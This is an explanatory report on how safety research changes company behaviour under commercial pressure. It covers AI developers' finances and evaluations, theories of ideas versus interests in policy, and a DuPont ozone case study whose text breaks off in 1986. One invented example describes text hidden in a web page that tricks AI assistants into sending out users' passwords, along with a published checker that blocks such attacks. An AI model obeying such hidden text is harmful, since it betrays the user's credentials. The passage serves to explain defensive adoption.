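# How safety research changes what companies do when money is at stake

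## How safety research can reach a company, and how to tell whether it mattered

Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm a technology may do. The researchers may work inside or outside the company that sells it. Chemists have done safety research on refrigerants, and computer scientists have done it on face-recognition software. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of that work consists of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do that people use to judge risk.

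Researchers can publish a warning or a method, but someone with authority in the company has to act on it. Acting usually has a safety cost, meaning a loss of money, computing power, time, customers or product quality. It is hard to show that research led a company to accept that loss, because companies have many reasons of their own to make products safer.

### Who does the research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical research into the safety of advanced AI and 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a nonprofit that tests models. Most university groups have ten or fewer. The numbers are rough because they come from team pages, LinkedIn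 profiles and published output, and they exclude company staff who work on safety only part of the time. One reader, noting how much earlier estimates had to be raised, suggested that the true total could be 1.5 or 2 times as large.

Headcount is also a poor measure of who can study the newest models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety work moving from universities to companies and nonprofits, partly because training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Company researchers have access to the models and the chips, but they publish through their employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

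*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks. But in the same paper Steven Adler, who used to work there, recalls pushback on several projects. Either way, an outsider who finds no published work on a problem cannot conclude that the company has done none.

### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure comes from revenue, investors and rivals, and pushes companies to release sooner, spend less on safety or keep users engaged. The best figures are Anthropic's, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public in November 2026. They may not apply to a developer like Google, which can fund AI from its other businesses.

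Anthropic's largest expense is computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. It also has spending commitments of about $901 billion, of which about $71 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), which takes the figures from the prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. That is roughly $6 billion a month, and much of it is due whatever the demand. Revenue comes mostly from usage, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out, so a model that stays in testing earns nothing from customers while these payments fall due. But Anthropic also held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a delay of a month or two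 would hurt the company without threatening its survival.

Safety researchers need some of the same computers for their experiments as colleagues who want to make the next model more capable. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three used most of their research computing for something other than the final training of released models. Safety researchers and their colleagues presumably compete for that share.

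Competition adds pressure too, because two extra months of testing can use up a developer's whole time in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model ability for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (July 2026).

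Investors add to this indirectly. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, explains that the company's seven founders keep just over half the votes, so new shareholders cannot outvote them. They can still sell their shares, which matters to a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Competition for capital also affects other developers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI hurried to secure investors before Anthropic's listing;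 OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models.

### The channels

Published research can affect a company's decisions in several ways, and each requires a specific person to take a specific action.

Safety research reaches a company most directly as a method that engineers can use. A researcher describes a way to train or monitor a model, and an engineer tries it, finds that it works and puts it into the product. Nobody has to believe in a catastrophe for this to happen. A technique that stops a model from gaming its tests also makes the model more useful, so the company may want it for that reason. This stops working when the method is expensive. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility, more as a worry than a finding, that managers would then prefer to keep the method quiet, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

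Staff can argue for a change, refuse to do certain work, or resign. This works when a manager judges that losing the person, or having them speak in public, would be worse than giving way. Recruits can have a similar influence if enough of the people a company wants choose their employer by its conduct. Such people are valuable, and Mowshowitz cites a figure of more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue for each Anthropic employee. The State of AI, a news site, describes an employee named Coxon who was drawn to Anthropic in 2026 by its reputation for safety. Coxon, who has since left, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A reputation for safety can attract people who care about it without giving them much power once they join.

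Safety research can also reach a company through outside tests and audits. A third-party evaluator examines a model or the company's safety practices and reports what it finds, and managers then have to fix any problems or defend leaving them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. An evaluator with such access can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey. But the company decides what the evaluator sees, even when it lets evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

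Press coverage of a technical result has little effect on a company unless customers, legislators or the company's own staff react to it. Companies know this, which helps to explain the communications review at OpenAI. It also helps to explain the six-month embargo that, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *On closed-door AI safety research*, Google DeepMind placed on some papers. Companies also use the press to advertise their own caution.

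Safety research can reach a company through its customers, when a buyer reads a test result and writes a requirement into a contract or moves to a competitor. Customers have more leverage than their number suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that about 250 of them pay Anthropic $10 million or more a year. Moving is easier when the products are alike, and Stanford HAI (2026) found four companies' best models nearly level in public ratings in March 2026, with competition shifting towards cost and reliability. However, buyers will mostly pay for protection for themselves. A bank wants an assistant that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

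Courts and insurers put a price on harm to outsiders. A claimant's lawyer can cite safety research as evidence that a danger was foreseeable, and an insurer can respond to the same research by raising the premium or demanding safeguards. This probably works best for harms of moderate size, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

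The remaining channel is law, through which legislators or regulators turn a finding into a duty, with a penalty that makes ignoring it expensive. Law can reach companies that have ignored the other channels, and companies often change early when they expect it. The prospect of regulation also gives developers a stake in each other's conduct. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation affecting all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Governments can also discourage safety efforts, and Goel notes that the same prospectus lists political backlash against the company's positions on safety and regulation as a business risk.

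One piece of research may reach a company through several channels at once. A newspaper reports an evaluator's finding and a senator's aide reads the story, while an engineer who read the original report has already started on a fix. Any of the three could be credited with the company's change.

### Four degrees of influence

"The company responded" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four degrees.

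1. A statement. An executive acknowledges the problem in a speech, a blog post or an open letter.
2. A written policy. The company publishes a rule for itself. The main example in AI is the frontier safety policy, which sets out which model capabilities would require which safeguards, and what the company will do if they are missing.
3. A changed practice. Engineers train, test or release models differently from before.
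4. A changed practice that cost something. The company gave up money, computing power, time, customers or quality. Where the change followed research and the company would not have made it for profit alone, it counts as costly adoption.

Some of a company's statements about risk carry more weight than others. The State of AI observes that Anthropic had long been able to talk about existential risk with few consequences, and that such talk was even useful as advertising, whereas management is legally accountable for the risks it lists in a prospectus. Even so, a company can fully describe a danger to investors without changing what it does.

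The fourth degree is the hardest to see from outside, since companies rarely publish what they gave up. Globaia, summarising an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, which is the figure an outsider would most have wanted.

A change of a higher degree does not necessarily do more good. A free fix that every developer adopts in a week may prevent more harm than an expensive one that a single developer keeps up for years. Cost matters here as evidence of whether research led to a change, because a company could have other reasons to make a change that pays for itself.

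### Would the company have done it anyway?

The counterfactual problem is that nobody can observe the same company in a world where the research never appeared. Agreement between companies does not solve it. Several frontier developers have adopted similar safety policies, but the first to write one did not necessarily influence the others. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that they may all have been responding to the same pressure from regulators.

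A stronger doubt is that outside safety work may only replace what the company would have done itself. Suppose a company does safety work until one more unit would cost more than it saves by preventing lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. Call that amount of work *S*. If outsiders supply an amount *x* of the same kind of work for free, the company needs to supply only *S* − *x*. The total is still *S*, and the outsiders have saved the company money. On this view, a charity that pays for tools a developer would have built two months later makes them available at most two months earlier.

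The argument assumes that the outside work is a close substitute for the company's own, and that *x* is smaller than *S*. It fails where researchers do something the company would never have paid for, such as exposing a flaw in its best-selling product. It also fails where research changes *S*, either by showing that a danger is larger than managers thought or by giving legislators grounds to make neglect more expensive. Companies also do not calculate this neatly. A manager given a good free tool may hire people to run it, so that the company ends up spending more. Still, the argument is a good reason not to count every adopted method as a gain.

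If only cautious companies adopt an expensive safeguard, they slow down, and customers and investors may move to reckless ones. The research would then have changed one company's conduct, but could have left the most capable models with less careful companies. This is more likely when the safeguard's cost is large compared with the normal shifts in competition between the companies.

### Four tests

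No single observation settles the counterfactual, but four questions narrow it down.

1. Did the change follow the research, or some other event? Dates help, and internal documents help more. A change that comes two years after a paper and two weeks after a lawsuit probably owes more to the lawsuit, though the lawyers may have relied on the paper.
2. Did the company bear a cost? The figure to look for is the net one, after any customers won or fines avoided.
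3. Did firms exposed to the research behave differently from firms that were not? This comes closest to an experiment. Its weakness is that firms often choose their exposure: a company that invites evaluators in may be one that was going to improve regardless. Published research also reaches everybody, which leaves nobody to compare with.
4. Did the change last once it became expensive? Many safeguards are cheap on the day a company announces them. The informative moment comes later, when a rival releases something better or the bill grows.

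An invented case shows how they work together. A developer called Harrow sells an AI assistant that reads web pages and acts on them. In March, a university group shows that text hidden in a page can trick such assistants into sending out a user's passwords, and publishes a checking program that blocks most of these attacks. In April, a bank that pays Harrow $60 million a year loses data to such an attack and threatens to leave. In May, Harrow installs the checker for everyone. This costs $40 million a year, of which $25 million is for business customers and $15 million is for people who use the assistant free.

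The dates alone suggest that the bank prompted the change. But suppose a former engineer later produces messages showing that a team at Harrow began adapting the checker in March, a week after the paper came out. In that case, the research gave Harrow the method and led it to start, and the bank perhaps made the work more urgent. The business half of the change pays for itself, since spending $25 million keeps a $60 million contract. The free half brings in no obvious revenue, so only that half could count as costly adoption.

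Two of Harrow's rivals also sell to banks. The university group briefs one of them privately before publication, and that rival installs a checker in June. The other gets no briefing and waits until the following year. This suggests that contact with the researchers sped things up, although the first rival had asked for the briefing and might have acted early anyway. In November a competitor releases a faster assistant, and to keep up, Harrow switches the checker off for free users but keeps it for business customers. The research probably brought the safeguard forward for everyone, and Harrow appears to have kept it on for free users for about six months at a net cost to itself.

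## Ideas or interests: rival explanations of why companies and policies change

When a company changes its conduct after a warning, its managers may have come to believe something new, or they may have seen that the change would protect material interests. These interests are what the company or its owners stand to gain or lose in money, market share or legal exposure. Economists and political scientists have argued over these two explanations for about a century, mostly about governments, and people who argue about AI companies now use the same theories. The answer also affects what a safety researcher should do. It makes sense to get the facts right and explain them well if ideas can change conduct on their own, but if interests decide, the researcher might do better to work on companies' incentives.

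### Ideas that change minds

John Maynard Keynes ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, his 1936 book on unemployment, by asking whether his proposals would fail because the interests they thwarted were stronger than the ones they served. He predicted that they would not, because he thought people vastly exaggerate the power of vested interests compared with "the gradual encroachment of ideas". He argued that ideas gain influence across generations, since few people take up new theories of economics or politics after the age of 25 or 30, and officials and politicians therefore mostly apply what they learned when they were young.

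Keynes gave no cases to support this, and he had a theory of his own to promote. If the lag were decades long, safety research would be nearly useless to a company that releases several models a year. But the lag depends on the age of the people in charge, and someone who accepted an argument about AI risk as a student may be leading a team at a frontier developer by 30.

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, describes a faster route, through an epistemic community. He defines this as a network of experts who press for policy and who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Economists as a whole are only a profession, but a group of Keynesian economists working for a particular programme could be an epistemic community.

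The process starts with officials who do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. A diplomat negotiating over the ozone layer, the subject of Haas's case study, cannot work out the national interest without someone to explain the chemistry. The diplomat asks specialists, who explain the causes and also offer a view about what to do. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes routine. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, so they often ask only after a crisis, which is sometimes set off by news of the experts' own finding.

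Haas also proposes a test to distinguish experts from lobbyists. If evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would keep arguing. In a study of whaling in the same issue, the whale scientists formed such a community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not. The test is hard to pass, since few people abandon their career's work over an anomaly. Researchers also can't apply it until evidence undermines a group's beliefs.

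On this account, experts do not always win. Leaders may consult them to justify a decision already made, and blame them if it goes wrong. Haas reports that another contributor, G. John Ikenberry, found in his study of the economic settlement after the Second World War that economists could agree only in areas removed from political fights. The later literature does not show how common such limits are. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of it focuses narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. If scholars pick cases in which experts succeeded, they cannot tell how often experts were ignored.

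The economist Dani Rodrik goes further by questioning whether interests exist apart from ideas. In *The Political Economy of Ideas*, Rodrik and Mukand (2018) build a framework in which ideas and vested interests influence each other. The underlying argument can be explained using the usual economic model of choice, in which an actor picks the action *a* from a set *A* that best achieves some goal *U*, given a belief *m* about what each action will lead to. An analyst who explains everything by interests treats *U*, *m* and *A* as plain facts about the actor's position.

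Rodrik replies that *U*, *m* and *A* all depend partly on ideas. *U* depends on who people think they are, and a company's founder may want honour or a place in history as well as money. *m* is a theory about how the world works, and it can be wrong. *A* contains only the options somebody has thought of. In 1961, for example, South Korea's new military ruler, Park Chung-hee, jailed the country's leading businessmen and released them after they promised to make particular industrial investments. The economy then prospered, and the businessmen were hardly worse off for making investments they had not chosen. Similarly, a company may resist a safeguard as a pure cost and later find that customers will pay for it.

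Rodrik complains that analysts of interests reason after the fact. When a reform passes despite powerful opponents, they conclude that the opponents cannot have been so powerful, or that the reform didn't hurt them. His own account is open to a similar complaint, because if interests are themselves ideas, any change can be credited to ideas. Testing his account on a company would require documents from the time that show what managers thought was profitable before and after they read the research.

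### Interests that shape the rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the opposing case in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, credit him with undermining the idea that regulation arises solely to correct market failures. Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms acquire from government and use to keep out competitors. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation works "primarily for [the industry's] benefit".

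The mechanism comes from Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket 2021). Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million consumers $2 a year each and brings four companies $50 million each. No consumer will spend a day fighting over $2, but each company can spend millions on lobbyists, campaign donations and jobs for retiring politicians and still come out ahead. People now call the result regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the industry they should govern, although Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

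Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later offered a softer version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established manufacturer can afford it more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. So when a rule benefits an established firm, that is weak evidence that the firm arranged the rule, and even weaker evidence that the rule is bad.

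Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why campaigners and profiteers often end up on the same side. Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think the sales are wrong, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. A politician can take the bootleggers' money and repeat the Baptists' arguments. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presents this as an extension of Stigler's model and adds that such alliances need not be cynical, since the two groups may never meet.

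After the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, for example, new coal-fired power stations in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups' argument for cleaner air explains why there was a law, but the interests of eastern mining companies help to explain why it required scrubbers. These companies wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal, and if the rule had simply limited emissions, their customers would have switched to western coal. On this account, safety researchers should expect governments to adopt the parts of their advice that some established company can profit from.

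### Accounts that need both

The German sociologist Max Weber compared ideas to railway switchmen in an essay on the world religions. He argued that interests drive people forward, but their picture of the world has often determined which track they take. Two AI developers may want profit equally but spend their money differently. One will spend it on testing if its managers believe that businesses will pay extra for a reliable assistant, while the other will spend it on making its assistant charming if its managers believe that growth depends on how long people keep chatting. If Weber is right, research should matter most while a company still has several profitable options, and much less after it has committed its money to one.

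The American political scientist John Kingdon emphasized timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he described problems, proposals and political moods as three streams that mostly run separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares. Then an accident or an election opens what he called a policy window, and an advocate presents the finished proposal as a solution to whatever problem has people's attention. The window soon closes, so the proposal that gets adopted may simply be the one that was ready.

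Companies, like governments, have windows when change is more likely, such as after a lawsuit, a leak or a rival's accident. This makes it harder to use dates to work out what caused a change. On Kingdon's account, a company may act in a particular month because of a lawsuit, but what it does may come from a much older paper.

### AI researchers as experts and as scarce workers

Belfield (2020) applied two of these explanations in *Activism by the AI Community*, a review of campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019. He attributed the campaigns' successes to the campaigners being both an epistemic community and employees whom companies could not easily replace.

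For the first explanation, Belfield used Cross's five conditions for when experts persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; they have access to decision-makers; there is respected data and their goals fit those of existing institutions; they get involved at an early or technical stage; and they are credible and more united than their opponents. He judged that all five broadly held for AI researchers.

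The second explanation is bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side by refusing to agree while withstanding the harm to oneself. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time. Estimates of their number ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, which shows how loosely people could define the group. Still, the salaries suggest that companies wanted more of these specialists than they could find.

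The best-known success came at Google. The company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract.

Belfield's cases allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, though he does not try to separate them. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015. Their expertise helped put the subject on the agenda of the United Nations talks, but it did not produce a ban. The Google staff who protested against Maven could also stop working, and they ended a contract. In 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott a South Korean institute that they suspected of developing autonomous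 weapons with an arms company, and the institute soon said that it would not do so. These cases suggest that leverage matters more than expertise, although persuading dozens of governments is much harder than persuading one employer. The Maven protest also had little to do with safety research in the sense of tests and measurements, since the staff were objecting to the use of their work.

Workers have to exercise this kind of leverage again for every project. Two months after the Maven decision, Google's staff learned of a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and two of them called the prospect "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Belfield lists several things that could weaken the workers' position, including a larger supply of graduates, a shift from research to routine implementation, and newcomers who do not share the culture of the early conferences. Non-disclosure agreements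 already limited what staff could say in public, even after leaving. However, a small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can spread good practice as well as erode it. He calls this a "race to the top" and described how it works in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Anthropic funded research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before the work had any commercial use. The research attracted recruits, and Amodei encouraged them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Other companies then set up interpretability teams, some because their staff admired the work and others because they did not want to look less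 responsible than their rivals. Anthropic lost its hiring advantage and had to find something new to lead on. Customers can apply the same pressure if they choose a supplier for its safety.

Amodei's mechanism needs one company to begin for reasons other than immediate profit, but self-interest can then lead others to follow. A rival that sets up a team to stop losing recruits has made a change that pays for itself, so its move is not costly adoption, even if the leader's was. The race should therefore spread mainly practices that recruits and customers can see and that rivals can afford. An interpretability team costs some salaries and computing power, but a long release delay can make a developer lose its lead, and a recruit who admires the delay may still want to work on the best model.

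In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's sacrifices. That would also weaken the theory, because rivals are unlikely to match sacrifices that the leader minimizes to its own investors. When rivals do adopt a similar practice, they may be responding to the same regulators, as Dubach argued about frontier safety policies, or copying the form of the practice without its expensive parts.

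### Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

A company that can win recruits and customers by talking about danger might also win favourable laws that way. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. On this view, which applies Stigler's theory to safety research, warnings lead to rules that protect the companies that can afford to comply.

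Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law, SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. The exemption counts against Sacks's version, since a company that wanted to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them. It does not rule out a narrower version, in which a developer backs rules that it already meets but its large rivals do not. Anthropic has since drafted its own bill and sold shares to the public, so the question of whom its proposals benefit remains relevant.

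The most careful evidence on industry influence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

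Most of those interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks describes. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors, and two of those experts played the idea down. One said that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful and so had no market to protect, a reason that no longer holds. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Most of the experts did not think that American policy was already captured.

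The experts were more worried about how companies influence the debate. Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct lobbying came up in 13, and influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, in ten. Some experts saw Anthropic's frontier safety policy as agenda-setting too, because legislators might take a company's own rules as the starting point for law. The interviews show which worries were common among informed people in early 2024, but not how much any of these methods changed a law.

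Haas thought that uncertainty among policymakers gave experts their influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the same uncertainty can lead to capture, because policymakers who know that they do not understand AI seek help from those who do, and the dominant companies that supply the expertise have a stake in the answer. An epistemic community can therefore include people paid by the industry on which it advises governments. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws remedies, such as binding rules on contact between companies and government, from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

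Groups other than AI companies also have interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption, and that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies may have reasons to want AI held back. People who accuse others of capture can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem self-serving, citing Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Sacks also came to government from venture capital.

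Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, accepts that an executive can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and also gain commercially from saying so. This seems right, so proof of a commercial motive is weak evidence that a warning is insincere or false. It is more useful to look at what a company asks for, especially whether it supports rules that would cost it more than they would cost its rivals, or keeps supporting a rule after evidence has weakened the case for it.

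### What each account predicts

Most of these writers had governments in mind, so applying their theories to companies takes some extrapolation.

| Account | When change comes | Who pays | Which firms move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes: ideas spread slowly | Years or decades after the research | Possibly the company, against its interests | Firms whose leaders learned the idea young |
| Haas: experts guide the uncertain | After a shock that leaves managers unsure what they want | The company, if the experts persuade it | Firms with close ties to the experts |
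| Rodrik and Weber: ideas redirect interests | When managers see a profitable course they had missed | Often nobody, once the change pays for itself | Firms with little money sunk in the old course |
| Stigler: industry acquires its rules | When established firms can gain from a rule | Consumers and new competitors | Large established firms, through lobbying |
| Yandle: campaigners and profiteers align | When both want the same rule | Consumers and firms without a compliant product | Firms with a compliant product to sell |
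| Kingdon: ideas wait for a window | Suddenly, after a crisis, with a proposal already prepared | Depends on the proposal that was ready | Firms closest to the crisis |
| Belfield: scarce workers bargain | Within months of a credible threat to leave | The company, up to the cost of losing the staff | Firms that need rare staff and public goodwill |
| Amodei: a race to the top | After recruits or customers start to prefer a rival | Mostly the leader | One committed developer, then its closest competitors |

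## DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

Haas tested his theory on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In March 1988 the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced that it would stop producing them. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and on diplomatic files, and gave much of the credit to atmospheric scientists and the officials who worked with them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, concluded that DuPont had seen a way to profit from a ban. Business schools still argue about the case, and INSEAD uses *DuPont's Choice* (2026) to ask students why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

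### The chemistry

Researchers working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them safer than earlier refrigerants. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, later promoted them for use in spray cans and insulating foam and for cleaning electronics.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason they stay in the air once released. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Lovelock assumed that they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually break them down, and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

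1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys the molecules, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies.
2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a CFC molecule, which frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off a molecule of ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The new molecule, chlorine monoxide (ClO), meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

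The reaction leaves the chlorine atom free to react again, so a single atom can destroy a very large number of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs take so long to rise and break down that the damage would continue for decades after production stopped. In 1974, however, the ozone loss was only a calculation, and nobody had measured any.

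### A pledge and a request for time

In 1972, before the paper came out, DuPont invited other manufacturers to look into what became of the gases they were releasing. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Parts of the industry also attacked the two chemists personally, and one trade magazine suggested they were Soviet agents.

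After the paper appeared, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It repeated the promise in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975. But it also asked Congress to delay regulation for two or three years while research continued, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

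Maxwell and Briscoe portray DuPont's chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who thought it counterproductive to fight environmental laws directly. But Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the chairman telling a trade magazine, two weeks after the advertisement, that the ozone theory was "a load of rubbish".

DuPont's customers began to give up CFC propellants before regulators required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using them, and other large companies followed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Spray makers could switch easily because other propellants were cheaper and they could advertise the change. When federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had already stopped using them.

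The research had therefore reduced DuPont's sales within about a year, long before anyone confirmed the theory. American manufacturers now had more factory capacity than they needed and could not raise their prices in real terms for over a decade. Most European governments rejected a ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market. DuPont's managers had good reason to conclude that any further regulation should bind their European rivals too.

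### Why the search for substitutes stopped

DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in the 1970s. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts its spending in the second half of the decade at about $70 million, although another estimate is only $3–4 million a year. Its chemists found several candidates, including HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified it in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the candidates were either too toxic or too expensive, and refrigerator makers had no reason to pay several times as much for a fluid that cooled no better.

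In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the regulations beyond sprays and eventually ban CFCs. It was responding to a forecast by the National Academy of Sciences that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and users, to resist the proposal.

The Alliance hardly had to fight more regulation, because the predicted damage was shrinking and political interest was low. As Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* reported, newer Academy studies suggested that ozone loss might be half the earlier forecast, and the estimate then fell to 2–4%. Maureen Christie of the University of Melbourne describes how the early consensus also weakened because scientists had not found a clear decline in actual ozone levels. The press lost interest, and Ronald Reagan's new administration had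 little sympathy for more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more.

This episode partly supports Haas, since the company relaxed when the experts did. Yet even the lower forecast of a 2–4% ozone loss implied roughly 10–28% more skin cancer cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* cited experts in 1988 who estimated that each 1% loss could raise skin cancer by 5–7%. DuPont could have kept a small research programme going as insurance, but by Heckert's account it dropped the work because nobody would buy the result.

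### The change of 1986

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that large amounts of ozone had disappeared over Antarctica every spring since at least 1981. Atmospheric scientists had expected a slow decline over many decades and could not explain a sudden loss in one place. Farman blamed CFCs, with more confidence than the evidence then allowed, while others thought the cause might be natural. But people could picture a hole more easily than a downward trend. By the spring of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts in CFCs, and EPA officials were saying that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

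In June, two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to review the evidence for the company. They used much the same models as a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Their main concern was growth, because sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost spray-can business, and the company expected them to keep growing by several per cent a year.

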